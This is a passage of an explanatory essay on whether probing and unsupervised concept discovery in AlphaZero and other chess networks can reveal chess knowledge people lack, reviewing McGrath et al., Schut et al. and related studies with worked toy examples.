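# Can concept-based interpretability of game-playing AI discover knowledge that people lack?

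## How self-taught game players work and what counts as a concept

In concept-based interpretability, researchers search the numbers that a neural network computes for ideas such as "the king is exposed" or "this pawn is weak". Game-playing programs are an unusual subject for this research because some of the strongest have never seen a human game. The best known is AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017. It learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself until it was far stronger than any person. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked inside its chess network for concepts that people already had, found many, and closed by asking, "Can we go beyond finding human knowledge and learn something new?" The answer depends heavily on what "concept" and "new" mean, and both words are easier to define once we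 know how these programs work.

### From a position to a move

Before AlphaZero, the strongest chess programs judged a position by features that people had written into them, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, and then searched an enormous number of continuations. Stockfish, an open-source program that won a leading computer championship in 2016, worked this way. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules and left the judging to a neural network. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, reported that it lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish while examining about 80 thousand positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. (Eighty thousand a second is still hopelessly beyond a person.)

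The network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value, which estimates the game's result from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, shows how the network arrives at these outputs. White's third move brings a bishop to b5, where it attacks the knight that guards Black's central pawn. Black's two main replies, which many players today consider equally good, are bringing out the other knight (3...Nf6, the Berlin defence) and pushing a pawn at the bishop (3...a6).

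*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same study, describes the full layout. The program encodes the position as a stack of 119 grids, each containing 8 × 8 numbers. Twelve grids mark where each side's pieces of each type stand, and two more record repetitions. The program adds the same fourteen types of grid for each of the seven preceding positions, or for as many as the game has had. The last seven grids hold the side to move, the castling rights and two move counters. Because it is Black's turn, the program also turns the board around, so that the network always receives the position from the perspective of the player to move.

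This stack then passes through 20 layers. Each layer produces 256 grids of 8 × 8, which makes 16,384 numbers, and these are the layer's activations. From the second layer on, a layer copies the activations z of the layer before it, adds a correction g that it computes from them, and sets anything negative to zero:

z(l) = max(0, z(l−1) + g(z(l−1)))

The correction draws only on neighbouring squares, so information about a bishop's long diagonal takes several layers to cross the board. A researcher can stop the calculation after any layer and read off the 16,384 numbers as a vector. After the last layer the network splits into two branches, one for the value and one for the policy. The policy branch covers 73 possible ways of leaving each of the 64 squares, or 4,672 moves in all. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest.

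McGrath and colleagues compared four AlphaZero training runs on the Ruy Lopez position. Two came to prefer the Berlin defence and two preferred a pawn push. One trained network gave 92.8 per cent to the Berlin defence and 2.0 per cent to the pawn push, while another, which differed only in its random starting point, gave them 5.5 and 89.2 per cent. "What AlphaZero has learned" therefore always refers to one particular trained network, and a strong preference in that network may be an accident of its training run.

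AlphaZero normally refines the policy's initial move preferences by Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which runs many simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows a sequence of moves and replies, called a rollout, through a search tree. At every step it favours moves that the policy rates highly, that have led to good values so far and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the search averages the result into the values of the moves that led there. In the Ruy Lopez example, early simulations with the first network would follow the Berlin defence, and the search would try the pawn push only after the Berlin had received many visits or led to poor values. The program finally plays the move with the most visits, which need not be the one the policy rated highest.

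*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of a study that tried to teach AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters, compares AlphaZero's method to the way strong players think. A player notices what is important in the position, picks a couple of candidate moves, and calculates where each leads. In AlphaZero, the policy suggests the candidate moves and the search does the calculation. McGrath and colleagues studied only the network, which they describe as the intuitive side of the play, while Schut and colleagues also used the search. A network alone can play at grandmaster level. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examines one with 270 million parameters that plays standard chess at about 2750 Elo without explicit search.

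Elo is the usual scale of playing strength, and only the differences between ratings are meaningful. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half a win. The expected score is about 64 per cent with a 100-point lead and about 91 per cent with a 400-point lead. Frequent draws in top-level chess tend to compress rating differences.

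### What self-play puts into the network

Self-play is training in which a program learns only from games against itself. AlphaZero's network begins with random weights, so its first games are close to random too. The search chooses the moves for both sides, and each finished game leaves behind a set of positions with two records attached: how the search divided its visits among the moves (π), and how the game ended (r, which is −1, 0 or +1). Training then adjusts the network's weights θ so that its value v and policy p reduce the quantity

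(r − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared difference penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The logarithm penalises a policy that gives little probability to the moves the search favoured, and the term with c keeps the weights small. The improved network then guides the search in the next games, which provide better training targets. For chess, Silver and colleagues ran this loop over 44 million games in nine hours on thousands of specialised chips, and the program overtook Stockfish after about four hours. During training, the program runs 800 simulations for each move and adds noise to the policy so that it doesn't keep repeating the same play.

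The policy learns to predict the search's results, so a judgement that took 800 simulations at one stage of training can later be one the policy makes without any search. The network therefore comes to store some of what the search computed, and researchers can look for it there. This knowledge is specific to the game. The same training method works for chess, Go and shogi, but *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

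### Three definitions of a concept

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function that takes a position and returns a number. "Has the bishop pair" returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. "Mobility" returns a score for how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. They took some of these functions from Stockfish's evaluation and wrote 116 more themselves. A concept in this sense depends only on the position, not on any network. Any function of the position would qualify, but in practice somebody has to write it down first, which limits the use of this approach for finding something unknown.

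A concept can also be a direction in a layer's activation space. The activations for one position are a point z in a space of 16,384 dimensions, and the product v · z measures how far that point lies along the concept vector v. The two definitions are connected by the probe, a simple model that researchers train to predict a labelled concept from the activations. For a concept with a graded score, the probe predicts w · z + b, and the weights w are a direction. Researchers can also look for directions without labels, as Schut and colleagues do for dynamic concepts, such as plans, which appear over a sequence of positions rather than in a single one. The difficulty then is that every vector in the space is a direction, and there is no reason to think that most of them mean anything.

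So a direction must meet a further condition to count as a concept. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the grandmaster study, defines a concept as a unit of knowledge. It is knowledge because it helps with a task, as the concept of a beak helps someone pick out the beaks on birds, and it is a unit because it leaves out anything irrelevant. The test is transfer: a concept qualifies if teaching it to another learner, whether a network or a person, improves that learner's performance on unseen problems, even if no one has a word for the concept. A successful transfer shows that the learner gained something useful, but doesn't by itself show that it was a single unit.

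### The linearity assumption

Treating a concept as a direction assumes that the network encodes concepts linearly, so that a weighted sum of activations is enough to recover how much of the concept is present. Schut and colleagues call this a strong assumption. They defend it on the grounds that linear methods have recovered complex concepts from networks in several domains, and can find useful concepts even if they miss others.

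A board position already contains everything that follows from it, so no layer can add information. McGrath and colleagues compare this to an encrypted image, which holds the same amount of information as the original although nobody can tell what it shows. The assumption is that the layers put the information into a form that a calculation limited to weighted sums can use.

A linear probe will miss some concepts. If the network encodes a concept in a curved or conditional way, no single direction captures it. Because there are 16,384 activations, researchers also have to penalise a probe for using many of them, or it will fit noise. McGrath and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a network marks "the opponent's queen can be captured" on whichever square the queen occupies. A penalised probe would use only the squares where this happens most often, and would score badly even though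 the network had the full concept. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks a concept. Even when a probe succeeds, it may have found something that merely tends to accompany the concept.

### What the machine knows and what people know

Schut and colleagues describe their aim with two sets, M for what the machine knows and H for what people know, an idea they credit to an earlier talk by Been Kim, one of the coauthors. They think most interpretability research has stayed in the overlap, M∩H. H−M is what only people know, and M−H is machine-unique knowledge, which they want to find. Their example is move 37 of the second game between AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, and the Go champion Lee Sedol.

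A good candidate for H−M comes from the preprint by Schut and colleagues. In a drawn position, AlphaZero made a pawn move that forced the draw at once. A grandmaster objected that other moves also drew, carried no risk, and gave a human opponent many chances to go wrong: "An engine doesn't understand the concept of practical play". AlphaZero had only faced an equally strong opponent, and its training gave it no reason to prefer a difficult draw to an easy one.

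Neither set is clear-cut in practice. M varies with the training run, as the Ruy Lopez figures show. H isn't stored anywhere, so researchers have to estimate it from recorded games, textbooks, the code of older engines and the players themselves. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because people have built up knowledge of it over a long time, which they think gives a well-defined estimate of H, and partly because a concept's usefulness is easier to check in chess than at the frontiers of science or medicine. Their preprint also uses "representational space" and "knowledge" interchangeably, which is a substantial assumption, because a network might represent a distinction without using it well.

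### Four senses of new knowledge

Something a researcher finds in M−H could be new in four different ways, and a puzzle from the grandmaster study shows how hard these are to tell apart. White's queen and rooks are ready to attack Black's king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 to regroup the pieces on the other side of the board. According to Schut and colleagues, only this slow plan keeps White's advantage. The grandmaster who received the puzzle chose the capture.

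AlphaZero may have a new concept here, which Schut and colleagues can describe only as dynamic manoeuvres that span the board and which might need a word of its own. Or it may have a new combination of known concepts, since any strong player knows how to regroup and how to switch play from one wing to the other. The novelty may also lie in judging when a known concept matters. The grandmaster knew how to regroup, but may not have thought of it with the pieces already aimed at the king. Schut and colleagues lean towards this reading, and conjecture more generally that people have prior biases about which concepts are relevant in which positions. Finally, the move may depend on calculation that no person could carry out. The main line they print for the queen move runs to eight White moves and seven replies, with side variations. If the move is good only because all such lines work, knowing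 the idea behind it would not be enough to play it.

Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. They set computing power aside and call the other two "superhuman knowledge". New ways of reasoning seem to include new combinations and new judgements of relevance, so a demonstration of superhuman knowledge in their sense need not involve any concept that people lacked. Computing power is also not fully separate from knowledge. In their preprint, they acknowledge that nobody can transfer computing capacity to a person, but add that this capacity may turn up ideas that a person can learn.

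There are four views on whether this research can discover knowledge that people lack. The first is that probing finds only what people already know, because somebody has to define a concept before researchers can probe for it. The second, more hopeful view is that researchers can extract new concepts from the activations and the search together, without human labels, and then teach them. The third, which opposes both, is that AlphaZero's superhuman strength is mostly calculation, and that concepts, old or new, account for little of it. The fourth is that people do get new ideas from the programs, but by studying their play rather than their internals. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) lends this view some support, reporting that game-playing agents have produced novel ideas that changed how expert communities approach their games.

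## The view that probing finds only what people already know

McGrath and colleagues found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero by probing. If researchers can probe only for concepts that somebody has already defined, this result is no evidence that probing will discover new ones. Their study is still the place to start, because it shows how much a self-taught network shares with human chess theory and where the two differ.

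### Training and scoring a probe

McGrath and colleagues picked 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, an archive of human games. They computed the value of every concept for every position, recorded AlphaZero's activations on the same positions, and removed duplicates. For each concept with a graded score, they drew 100,000 positions to train the probes, 30,000 to tune them and 30,000 to test them. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so rare concepts had as few as 50,363 training positions.

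The concepts from Stockfish 8 include its scores for material, king safety, mobility, space and threats, and its total score for the position. The 116 concepts that the researchers wrote themselves are more specific. They include forks, pins, open files that both sides are contesting, and many details of pawn structure.

Take mobility. The probe predicts the score from the activations z as w · z + b, and training chooses the weights w and the constant b to make this quantity as small as possible:

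average of (w · z + b − c)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|)

Here c is the score that Stockfish gives, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, so the probe uses only a small fraction of the activations. McGrath and colleagues chose λ from a few values between 0.003 and 0.1, using whichever worked best on the tuning positions. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe converts the weighted sum into a probability. AlphaZero's own weights stay fixed.

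The researchers scored graded concepts by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. For yes-or-no concepts, they used twice the accuracy minus one, so coin-flipping scores 0 and 90 per cent accuracy scores 0.8.

A high score means little by itself, because a concept may be easy to read off the board. McGrath and colleagues therefore trained probes on the raw input too. They also trained probes on a network with random weights, because spreading a position over thousands of numbers can alone make a concept easier to recover. Finally, they replaced the labels with random ones, and the score was zero everywhere, so the probes couldn't fit arbitrary labels.

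### What the probes found

The researchers trained a separate probe for each concept at every layer and at many points in a million-step training run. They presented the results in "what–when–where plots", each of which shows how the score for one concept changes with training and depth.

In many of the plots, the probes' score stays low at every layer until about 32,000 training steps. After that, it rises quickly through the early layers and levels off, usually after the tenth. The probes did well even on some complex concepts. From 64,000 steps on, a weighted sum of activations at the tenth layer predicted Stockfish's total score with an r² above 0.75. Accuracy in predicting whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move kept rising through the whole network, so the network seems to compute at least one move ahead without the search. A second training run gave very similar plots.

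A good score shows that someone can recover a concept from the activations, which doesn't mean that the network uses it. To get closer to use, McGrath and colleagues turned the method round and predicted the network's value v from the concepts:

v ≈ tanh(w · c + b)

In this formula, c lists the concept scores for a position, and tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and +1. The first fit used only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. By about 128,000 steps the weights, measured in pawns, had settled close to the values beginners learn, usually three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. The second fit used six of Stockfish's broader concepts. Material and space mattered first, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility became significant only after 8,000 steps and grew substantially from 32,000.

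Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the coauthors, found a similar order of learning. Before seeing the other results, he studied matches between versions of AlphaZero from different points in one training run. The 32,000-step version had won all 100 of its games against the 16,000-step version, and he attributed this to the earlier version's crude grasp of material. In matches between later versions, the main difference he saw was in king safety, especially in judging which attacks would succeed.

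AlphaZero's openings didn't develop the way human openings did. It began with no preference among White's twenty possible first moves (4.32 bits of entropy) and gradually came to favor some over others (2.86 bits on average). In recorded human games from before 1800, nearly everyone pushed the king's pawn two squares (0.33 bits), but by the end of the twentieth century top players' first moves had become more varied (1.87 bits). McGrath and colleagues don't know why the two differ. The comparison is a bit uneven because the human records come mostly from fairly expert players, whereas AlphaZero's include games it played as a beginner.

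### Why a probe cannot return an unknown concept

A probe learns from labelled positions, and McGrath and colleagues used more than 50,000 for each concept. Somebody has to write a program that produces the labels or sort the positions by hand, and both require having the concept in some form. Training then finds the weights that best reproduce those labels. A high score means the activations carry the concept, while a low score means they may not. Neither result can reveal a concept that nobody had labelled.

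A toy network makes this concrete. Suppose it judges positions by two independent yes-or-no features. One, a, is whether the player has an extra pawn. The other, u, is a property that nobody has ever described. The layer has just two activations, and each of them mixes the two features: z₁ = a + u and z₂ = a − u + 1. The network's value is 0.6a + 0.4u. There are four kinds of position, all equally common:

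| Extra pawn (a) | Undescribed feature (u) | z₁ | z₂ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0 |

A researcher labels each position by whether it has an extra pawn, then trains a probe on those labels. If we ignore the penalty, she gets ½z₁ + ½z₂ − ½, which is always right. The probe ½z₁ − ½z₂ + ½ would recover u equally well, but she can't train it because she can't label the positions for u.

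She could also try to predict the network's value from the extra pawn alone. This gives an r² of 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69, so she would learn that the extra pawn doesn't explain 31 per cent of the variation in that value, but not what does. With a real network, she couldn't even be sure that the explanation was something unknown. The gap might come from familiar concepts that she had left out, or from known concepts that the network combines in a way that a simple formula can't capture.

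McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that probing "runs the risk of overlooking anything we have not included in our concept set" and biases researchers' understanding of the network towards the concepts on the list. They supplemented their probes with non-negative matrix factorisation, which needs no labels. Schut and colleagues later based their search for new concepts on extracting concepts without labels.

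I think the argument is sound, but it proves slightly less than the name of this view suggests.

A probe can only test for something that somebody can compute, but people can compute many things that they don't know in any useful sense. No chess player works out Stockfish's total score in their head, for example. A researcher could have a program generate thousands of arbitrary functions of the position, probe for all of them, and perhaps find one that the network represents well and no player had considered. McGrath and colleagues didn't try this, and somebody would still have to work out what the function meant.

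Probing can also reveal that a familiar concept matters more, or less, than people thought. For AlphaZero's piece values there was no such surprise.

### What the concepts leave over

The study contains several signs that AlphaZero's network does something the study's list of concepts doesn't capture. The clearest is that the probes at first predicted Stockfish's score for threats better and better as AlphaZero trained, then worse as it became stronger still. Stockfish's material score, which adjusts the value of the pieces to the position, became harder to predict from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. A third score, imbalance, which concerns combinations of pieces, can be recovered from early layers but not from the last one.

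Most of the plots level off or fall after the early layers. McGrath and colleagues conclude that their concepts are "only probing earlier layers of the network" and that the later layers will need new techniques. They suggest that the later layers either select a move or compute features outside the concept set.

The score could fall in the later layers even if every concept involved were familiar, so the fall alone does not show that those layers contain alien concepts. The network may compute the threats early, use them for something else and then keep no copy that a weighted sum can find. It may also keep the information in a non-linear form.

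The problem may be the label, because Stockfish's threats score combines which threats exist with how much each is worth. A stronger AlphaZero could detect the same threats but value them differently. McGrath and colleagues found that probes did well on narrower questions, such as whether a player can capture the queen or faces checkmate next move. This suggests that the network does compute threats, and that the problem lies in Stockfish's valuation or in how widely the network spreads the information.

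The penalty on the weights may also lower some scores. Some of the lowest are for pawn concepts that a beginner can work out by counting, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the penalty affects pawn concepts more because there are usually more pawns on the board than any other kind of piece, so a probe needs more weights to cover them. If a probe can miss something this simple, a low score is poor evidence of an alien concept.

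None of this explains what the later layers are doing. The levelling-off shows that there is something the probes can't account for, but what lies outside the concept set may still be human knowledge, because Stockfish's scores and 116 extra functions cover only part of what strong players know.

### What a probe's mistakes can show

A probe's errors can point to something that its labels leave out. McGrath and colleagues examined the 0.05 per cent of test positions where their probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of these positions the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Many of the 12 came from the middle of a queen exchange, when one queen had been captured and the other was about to be.

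The researchers attribute this to how the two programs search. Stockfish searches further when pieces are being exchanged, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for upcoming captures. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the next capture itself. This look-ahead in the activations raised the probe's score for White, although the probe's labels didn't include it. This was the first combination of concept, layer and training step the researchers tried, so they hadn't searched for a striking case.

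The errors formed a pattern, but people had to look at the boards to see that the queen was hanging, and "can capture the queen" was already one of their concepts. If the 12 positions had shared a property that no player had a name for, the researchers might have been left with a puzzling group of positions.

Even a group of unexplained errors would have been useful. Researchers can define a concept by examples instead of a formula, so the errors could supply the labels for a new probe. McGrath and colleagues suggest something similar when they propose refining a concept by looking for what the probe's failures have in common. This method would be slow, and it would only find concepts close to ones people already had, because each error is a mistake about a known label.

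### Hex, Go and Stockfish

Other researchers were probing game-playing networks at about the same time. McGrath and colleagues mention a study by Charles Lovering and colleagues that examined whether an AlphaZero agent for Hex, a board game about connecting opposite sides, used concepts as well as represented them. McGrath and colleagues also cite work on Go programs that took its concepts from people's annotations in ordinary language. Such annotations are a broader source than an engine's code, but the work still starts from what people have put into words.

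In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) studied Stockfish itself. Since version 12, Stockfish has been able to evaluate positions with a small neural network instead of its hand-written formula, and the change immediately made it about 80 Elo points stronger. Version 14.1 still had both, so they could compare the two on the same 100,000 positions. They found that a weighted sum of the old formula's concepts explained less than half of the variation in the network's evaluations.

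That figure should be read with some caution. They also estimated how much each concept contributes to r², averaged over combinations of concepts. These contributions should add up to the r² of the full set, and for the network they total about 0.75, which would leave only a quarter unexplained. With either figure, some of the unexplained part could come from the network combining the old concepts non-linearly.

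King safety contributes 0.086 to r² for the hand-written formula and only 0.019 for the network, and Pálsson and Björnsson found no clear counterpart to the formula's version inside the network. Yet the network judges attacks on the king better than the formula does. In positions where the network and the formula disagreed about who was clearly ahead, they found that the formula often exaggerated the danger from a rook or queen that could attack the king immediately. So despite the probe's low score, the network takes king safety into account, and it has apparently found a better way to assess it than the one programmers wrote down.

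Whether this counts as new knowledge depends on what "new" means. King safety is one of the oldest ideas in chess, but a more accurate way of judging it might be worth learning. The probes show only that the network's evaluation of king safety differs from the formula's, not that it is more accurate. The comparison also gave new information about other familiar concepts. It found that the network gives less importance to material and more to passed pawns, which are pawns that no enemy pawn can stop.

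### Do later layers become alien?

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* draws a much bolder conclusion from a fall in probe accuracy. The researchers probed for six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight), in the 18-layer, 270-million-parameter transformer that plays without search. They took their standard positions from a set of 1,500 that experts had labelled by theme. They added 240 positions from Chess960, which shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start and so makes memorised openings useless. Experts rated above 2200 labelled 40 of these positions for each concept.

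The researchers tried three types of probe at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. A sparse linear probe much like the one used on AlphaZero performed best. Accuracy on standard chess reached about 80 to 85 per cent for well-defined concepts in the early layers, but typically dropped to between 50 and 65 per cent by layer 15. They describe this as a drift towards "alien representations".

Accuracy fell again when the researchers trained the probes on standard chess and tested them on Chess960. The sparse probe went from 83.6 to 72.4 per cent on knight outposts, and from 77.2 to 72.9 on control of the centre. The researchers describe the overall fall as 10 to 20 per cent, but their results show drops of about 1 to 12 percentage points, with an average of under 8. They conclude that the network relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract understanding.

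The Chess960 result fits that conclusion but is weak evidence about unknown concepts. The network plays far worse at Chess960, so its less orderly activations there are unsurprising. The fall with depth may have the same ordinary explanations as in AlphaZero. By layer 15, for example, the network may have turned its information about outposts into a preference for a particular move. The probes may also have had too little data. The most flexible of the three, a small neural network that reads a whole layer at once, did worst on every concept in standard chess. More flexible probes often do worse when they have too few examples, and here there were at most 1,500 standard positions.

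*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, September 2026) gives another reason not to treat a concept's depth in a network as a sign that it is strange to people. Litman examined Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players. Maia-3 takes an Elo rating as an input, so he could make it play like a weaker or stronger person without changing its weights. He looked at forks that attack the king and queen together, a tactic that every club player knows. He switched off each of the network's 128 attention heads, which pass information between squares, one at a time and measured how much the network's score for the forking move changed. From these changes he calculated the average depth of the heads that affected the score.

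As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, this average moved deeper by 0.88 of a layer for knight forks and by a little over half a layer for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. It rose at each of the 18 steps. A familiar idea can therefore depend more on later layers as play gets stronger. Quiet moves and blunders also shifted deeper, but by less than knight forks did.

Litman's result bears only indirectly on AlphaZero, because Maia-3 learned from human games and he measured which heads affect a move, not which concepts they represent. The result weakens the inference that a concept is unfamiliar to people because it appears deep in the network, but it can't show that AlphaZero's later layers hold only familiar ideas.

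## The view that new concepts can be extracted without human labels

A probe needs labelled positions, and people can label only what they can already describe or recognise. Researchers who hold the more hopeful view think AlphaZero's search can supply the labels instead. The search rejects far more continuations than it plays. If there is a reason for rejecting one, that reason may show up as a difference between the activations along the chosen and rejected lines, even if nobody has a word for it.

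### The case for learning from machines

Most people use a strong program to get answers, but Schut and colleagues also want people to learn the principles behind the answers. Their preprint gives the example of a program that diagnoses cancer better than doctors do. The program would be useful even if doctors didn't understand its reasons, but doctors who did could add them to their own knowledge and apply them to new cases.

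Proponents of this view think chess is a good test because AlphaZero learned through self-play and so was not limited to human ideas. People have learned from it by checking its evaluations of particular positions or by studying its games, where they noticed, for example, that it tends to push the pawns near the edge of the board. Schut and colleagues object that people using these methods still see the machine "through the lens of H", meaning that they mostly notice what their own concepts prepare them to notice. A search that starts from the network's activations should be less biased.

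Been Kim has argued that people may need a new language to communicate with machines about knowledge found only in machines. In the chess study, she and her coauthors avoid needing one by showing examples to people who are very good at spotting patterns. They borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a zone of things that a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. If any of AlphaZero's knowledge lies in that zone for anyone, it should for the world's best players.

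The general idea is older than the chess study. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described a version of it in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), but warned that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's views. Olah was then an interpretability researcher at OpenAI. In his proposal, called "microscope AI", people would train a network and study its insides to learn about the world. They would then use that knowledge to make decisions themselves, rather than let the network act. A chess player, for example, would study AlphaZero's network instead of asking it for moves. Olah has also guessed, calling it wild speculation, that AlphaGo Zero, an earlier self-taught Go program, must have abstractions that human players lack. He hopes that people could understand them with effort.

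Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have a further reason to want methods that need no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, point out that a language model trained to imitate people may copy their mistakes, and that one trained on people's ratings may make mistakes that the raters can't detect. They propose looking for the model's knowledge directly in its activations. The speaker in *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says this has to work without labels because, as systems get stronger, it becomes easier to measure how well they do a task than to know why they do it the way they do. Chess is an extreme case, since anyone can see who won a game but nobody can label its positions with the reasons for AlphaZero's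 moves.

Without labels, researchers need another condition that their target would meet. Burns and colleagues look for truth using consistency, since the negation of a true statement is false. Schut and colleagues look for chess concepts using the search's choice of some moves over others.

### From a search tree to a direction

The first step is to find positions where AlphaZero might know something unusual. Schut and colleagues had it play 1,308 games against itself, starting from a variety of openings because the trained program would otherwise repeat its play. They then compared the policy of the final network with that of a version from an earlier point in training, 75 Elo points weaker, and kept 3,974 positions in which the two preferred different moves. The weaker version was already extremely strong, so whatever separates the two is something that AlphaZero learned late. By the Elo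 formula, the final version should score about 61 per cent against the weaker one. (The preprint gives 68 per cent, which would take a lead of about 130 points.)

AlphaZero next searches each position. The researchers contrast the rollout it chose, which is the best line of play the search found for both sides, with inferior rollouts from the same search tree. An inferior rollout must have a value at least 0.2 lower, on a scale from −1 to +1, or clearly fewer visits. This rule is meant to exclude near-ties, where the choice of one line over another may be arbitrary. The rollouts are five or ten moves deep, counting each player's moves separately. For the ten-move rollouts, the researchers also use inferior rollouts that leave the chosen line later on.

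They then look for a vector v that ranks the chosen rollout above the inferior ones at every depth. If z⁺(t) is a layer's activations t moves into the chosen rollout, and z⁻(t, j) is the same for the inferior rollout that branches off at step j, the problem is to

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for all t ≤ T and j ≤ T − 5

T is the depth of the rollouts. As with the probes, keeping the sum ‖v‖₁ small forces most entries of v to zero. Schut and colleagues do this to try to remove anything irrelevant from the concept. The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the best v.

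AlphaZero may prefer a line because it increases something, such as piece activity, or because it avoids something, such as losing a piece. The researchers reverse the inequality for a concept that the chosen line avoids. This changes little mathematically, because if v solves one version, then −v solves the other.

The program turns the board around for each player, so the activations along a rollout alternate between White's view and Black's. Schut and colleagues therefore find some vectors using every position in the rollout, and others using only every second position, which gives concepts that belong to one player.

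To collect prototypes for v, Schut and colleagues take 30,000 positions from AlphaZero's games, run the search on each, and keep those in which the chosen rollout scores higher on v than an inferior one at every depth. One prototype is the position in which AlphaZero retreats its queen to c1 instead of capturing a pawn with a rook. The retreat relieves the pressure on Black's king and gives Black time to react, but they say White has no way to break through on that side. AlphaZero plans to bring the queen to c4, and in its main line the rooks go to e1 and c2 and the bishop to a4 before White pushes a pawn to e5.

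Suppose the inferior rollout here begins with the rook capture. The researchers compare v · z after the queen retreat with v · z after the capture, then repeat the comparison one reply later on each line, and so on to the full depth. If v · z is never lower on the queen's line, the position is a prototype, and no one has to explain what the regrouping achieves.

### What the inequalities can and cannot pin down

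The toy network from the discussion of probing shows what this method can recover. Its two activations are z₁ = a + u and z₂ = a − u + 1, where a is 1 if the player has an extra pawn and u is the feature that nobody has described.

Now suppose the researcher has a search tree as well as the activations. The chosen line leads to a position with both the pawn and u, where the activations are (2, 1). An inferior line leads to a position with the pawn but without u, where they are (1, 2). The inequality becomes v₁ − v₂ ≥ 0, which the correct direction for u, (½, −½), satisfies. She has therefore learned something from the search about a feature she has no name for, which she could not have done with any probe.

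Unfortunately, the inequality also holds for (1, 0), which counts the pawn as much as u does, and for (0, 0), which measures nothing and has the smallest possible sum. She can rule out (0, 0) by requiring a gap of at least 1 between the two lines, but then (½, −½) and (1, 0) tie, each with a sum of 1.

Schut and colleagues add further inferior rollouts to reduce noise and make it less likely that v mixes several concepts. In the toy network, this can have the opposite effect. If a second inferior line keeps u but loses the pawn, its activations are (1, 0), and the new condition is v₁ + v₂ ≥ 1. The only best solution is now (1, 0), a direction that adds together everything that made the chosen line good.

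The zero vector is a problem for the published formulas too. The inequalities in Schut and colleagues' preprint and in the main text of their journal article include no minimum gap, so the zero vector satisfies all of them, and no other vector has a smaller sum. They must have excluded it somehow, because a zero vector would pass every test on new positions (0 ≥ 0), whereas the vectors they found for Stockfish's concepts fail about a quarter of such tests. They probably just left the gap out of the write-up, but anyone repeating the work would need to know what it was.

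A larger difficulty is that a solution nearly always exists, even with a minimum gap. As printed, the formula takes one starting position, which gives about five inequalities with five-move rollouts and at most about 60 with ten-move rollouts. At the layers that Schut and colleagues searched, v has 16,384 entries to adjust. Unless the differences between the activations are weighted sums of one another, some v will satisfy all the inequalities, whatever gap the researcher chooses. Even if she tossed a coin to label the better position in each comparison, the solver would still return a vector.

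Having prototypes doesn't show that a vector is meaningful either, because even a meaningless vector has some. A direction unrelated to the choice of move would still favour the chosen line about half the time at each depth. If the five depths were independent, it would pass all five comparisons in one position out of 32, or about 940 of the 30,000. But successive positions in a rollout resemble each other, so the real number would probably be higher.

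Schut and colleagues accept that many of their vectors are useless for this purpose because they represent known concepts or apply to only one position. The case for the method therefore depends on what happens when a learner studies the prototypes.

### Teaching a weaker network

The first learner was another neural network. It had to understand chess without knowing the concept, so Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero from the same training run. For each concept, the student was the latest version whose preferred move matched the final network's in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. The final network was the teacher.

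They divided the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set, and adjusted the student's weights to reduce

the sum over training prototypes x of KL(πₜ(x), πₛ(x))

where πₜ(x) and πₛ(x) are the teacher's and the student's policies. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies are identical and becomes large when the student gives little probability to moves that the teacher favours. After training, the researchers counted how often the two networks preferred the same move in the test prototypes. Neither network searches during this test, so it measures whether the student's immediate judgement has moved closer to the teacher's.

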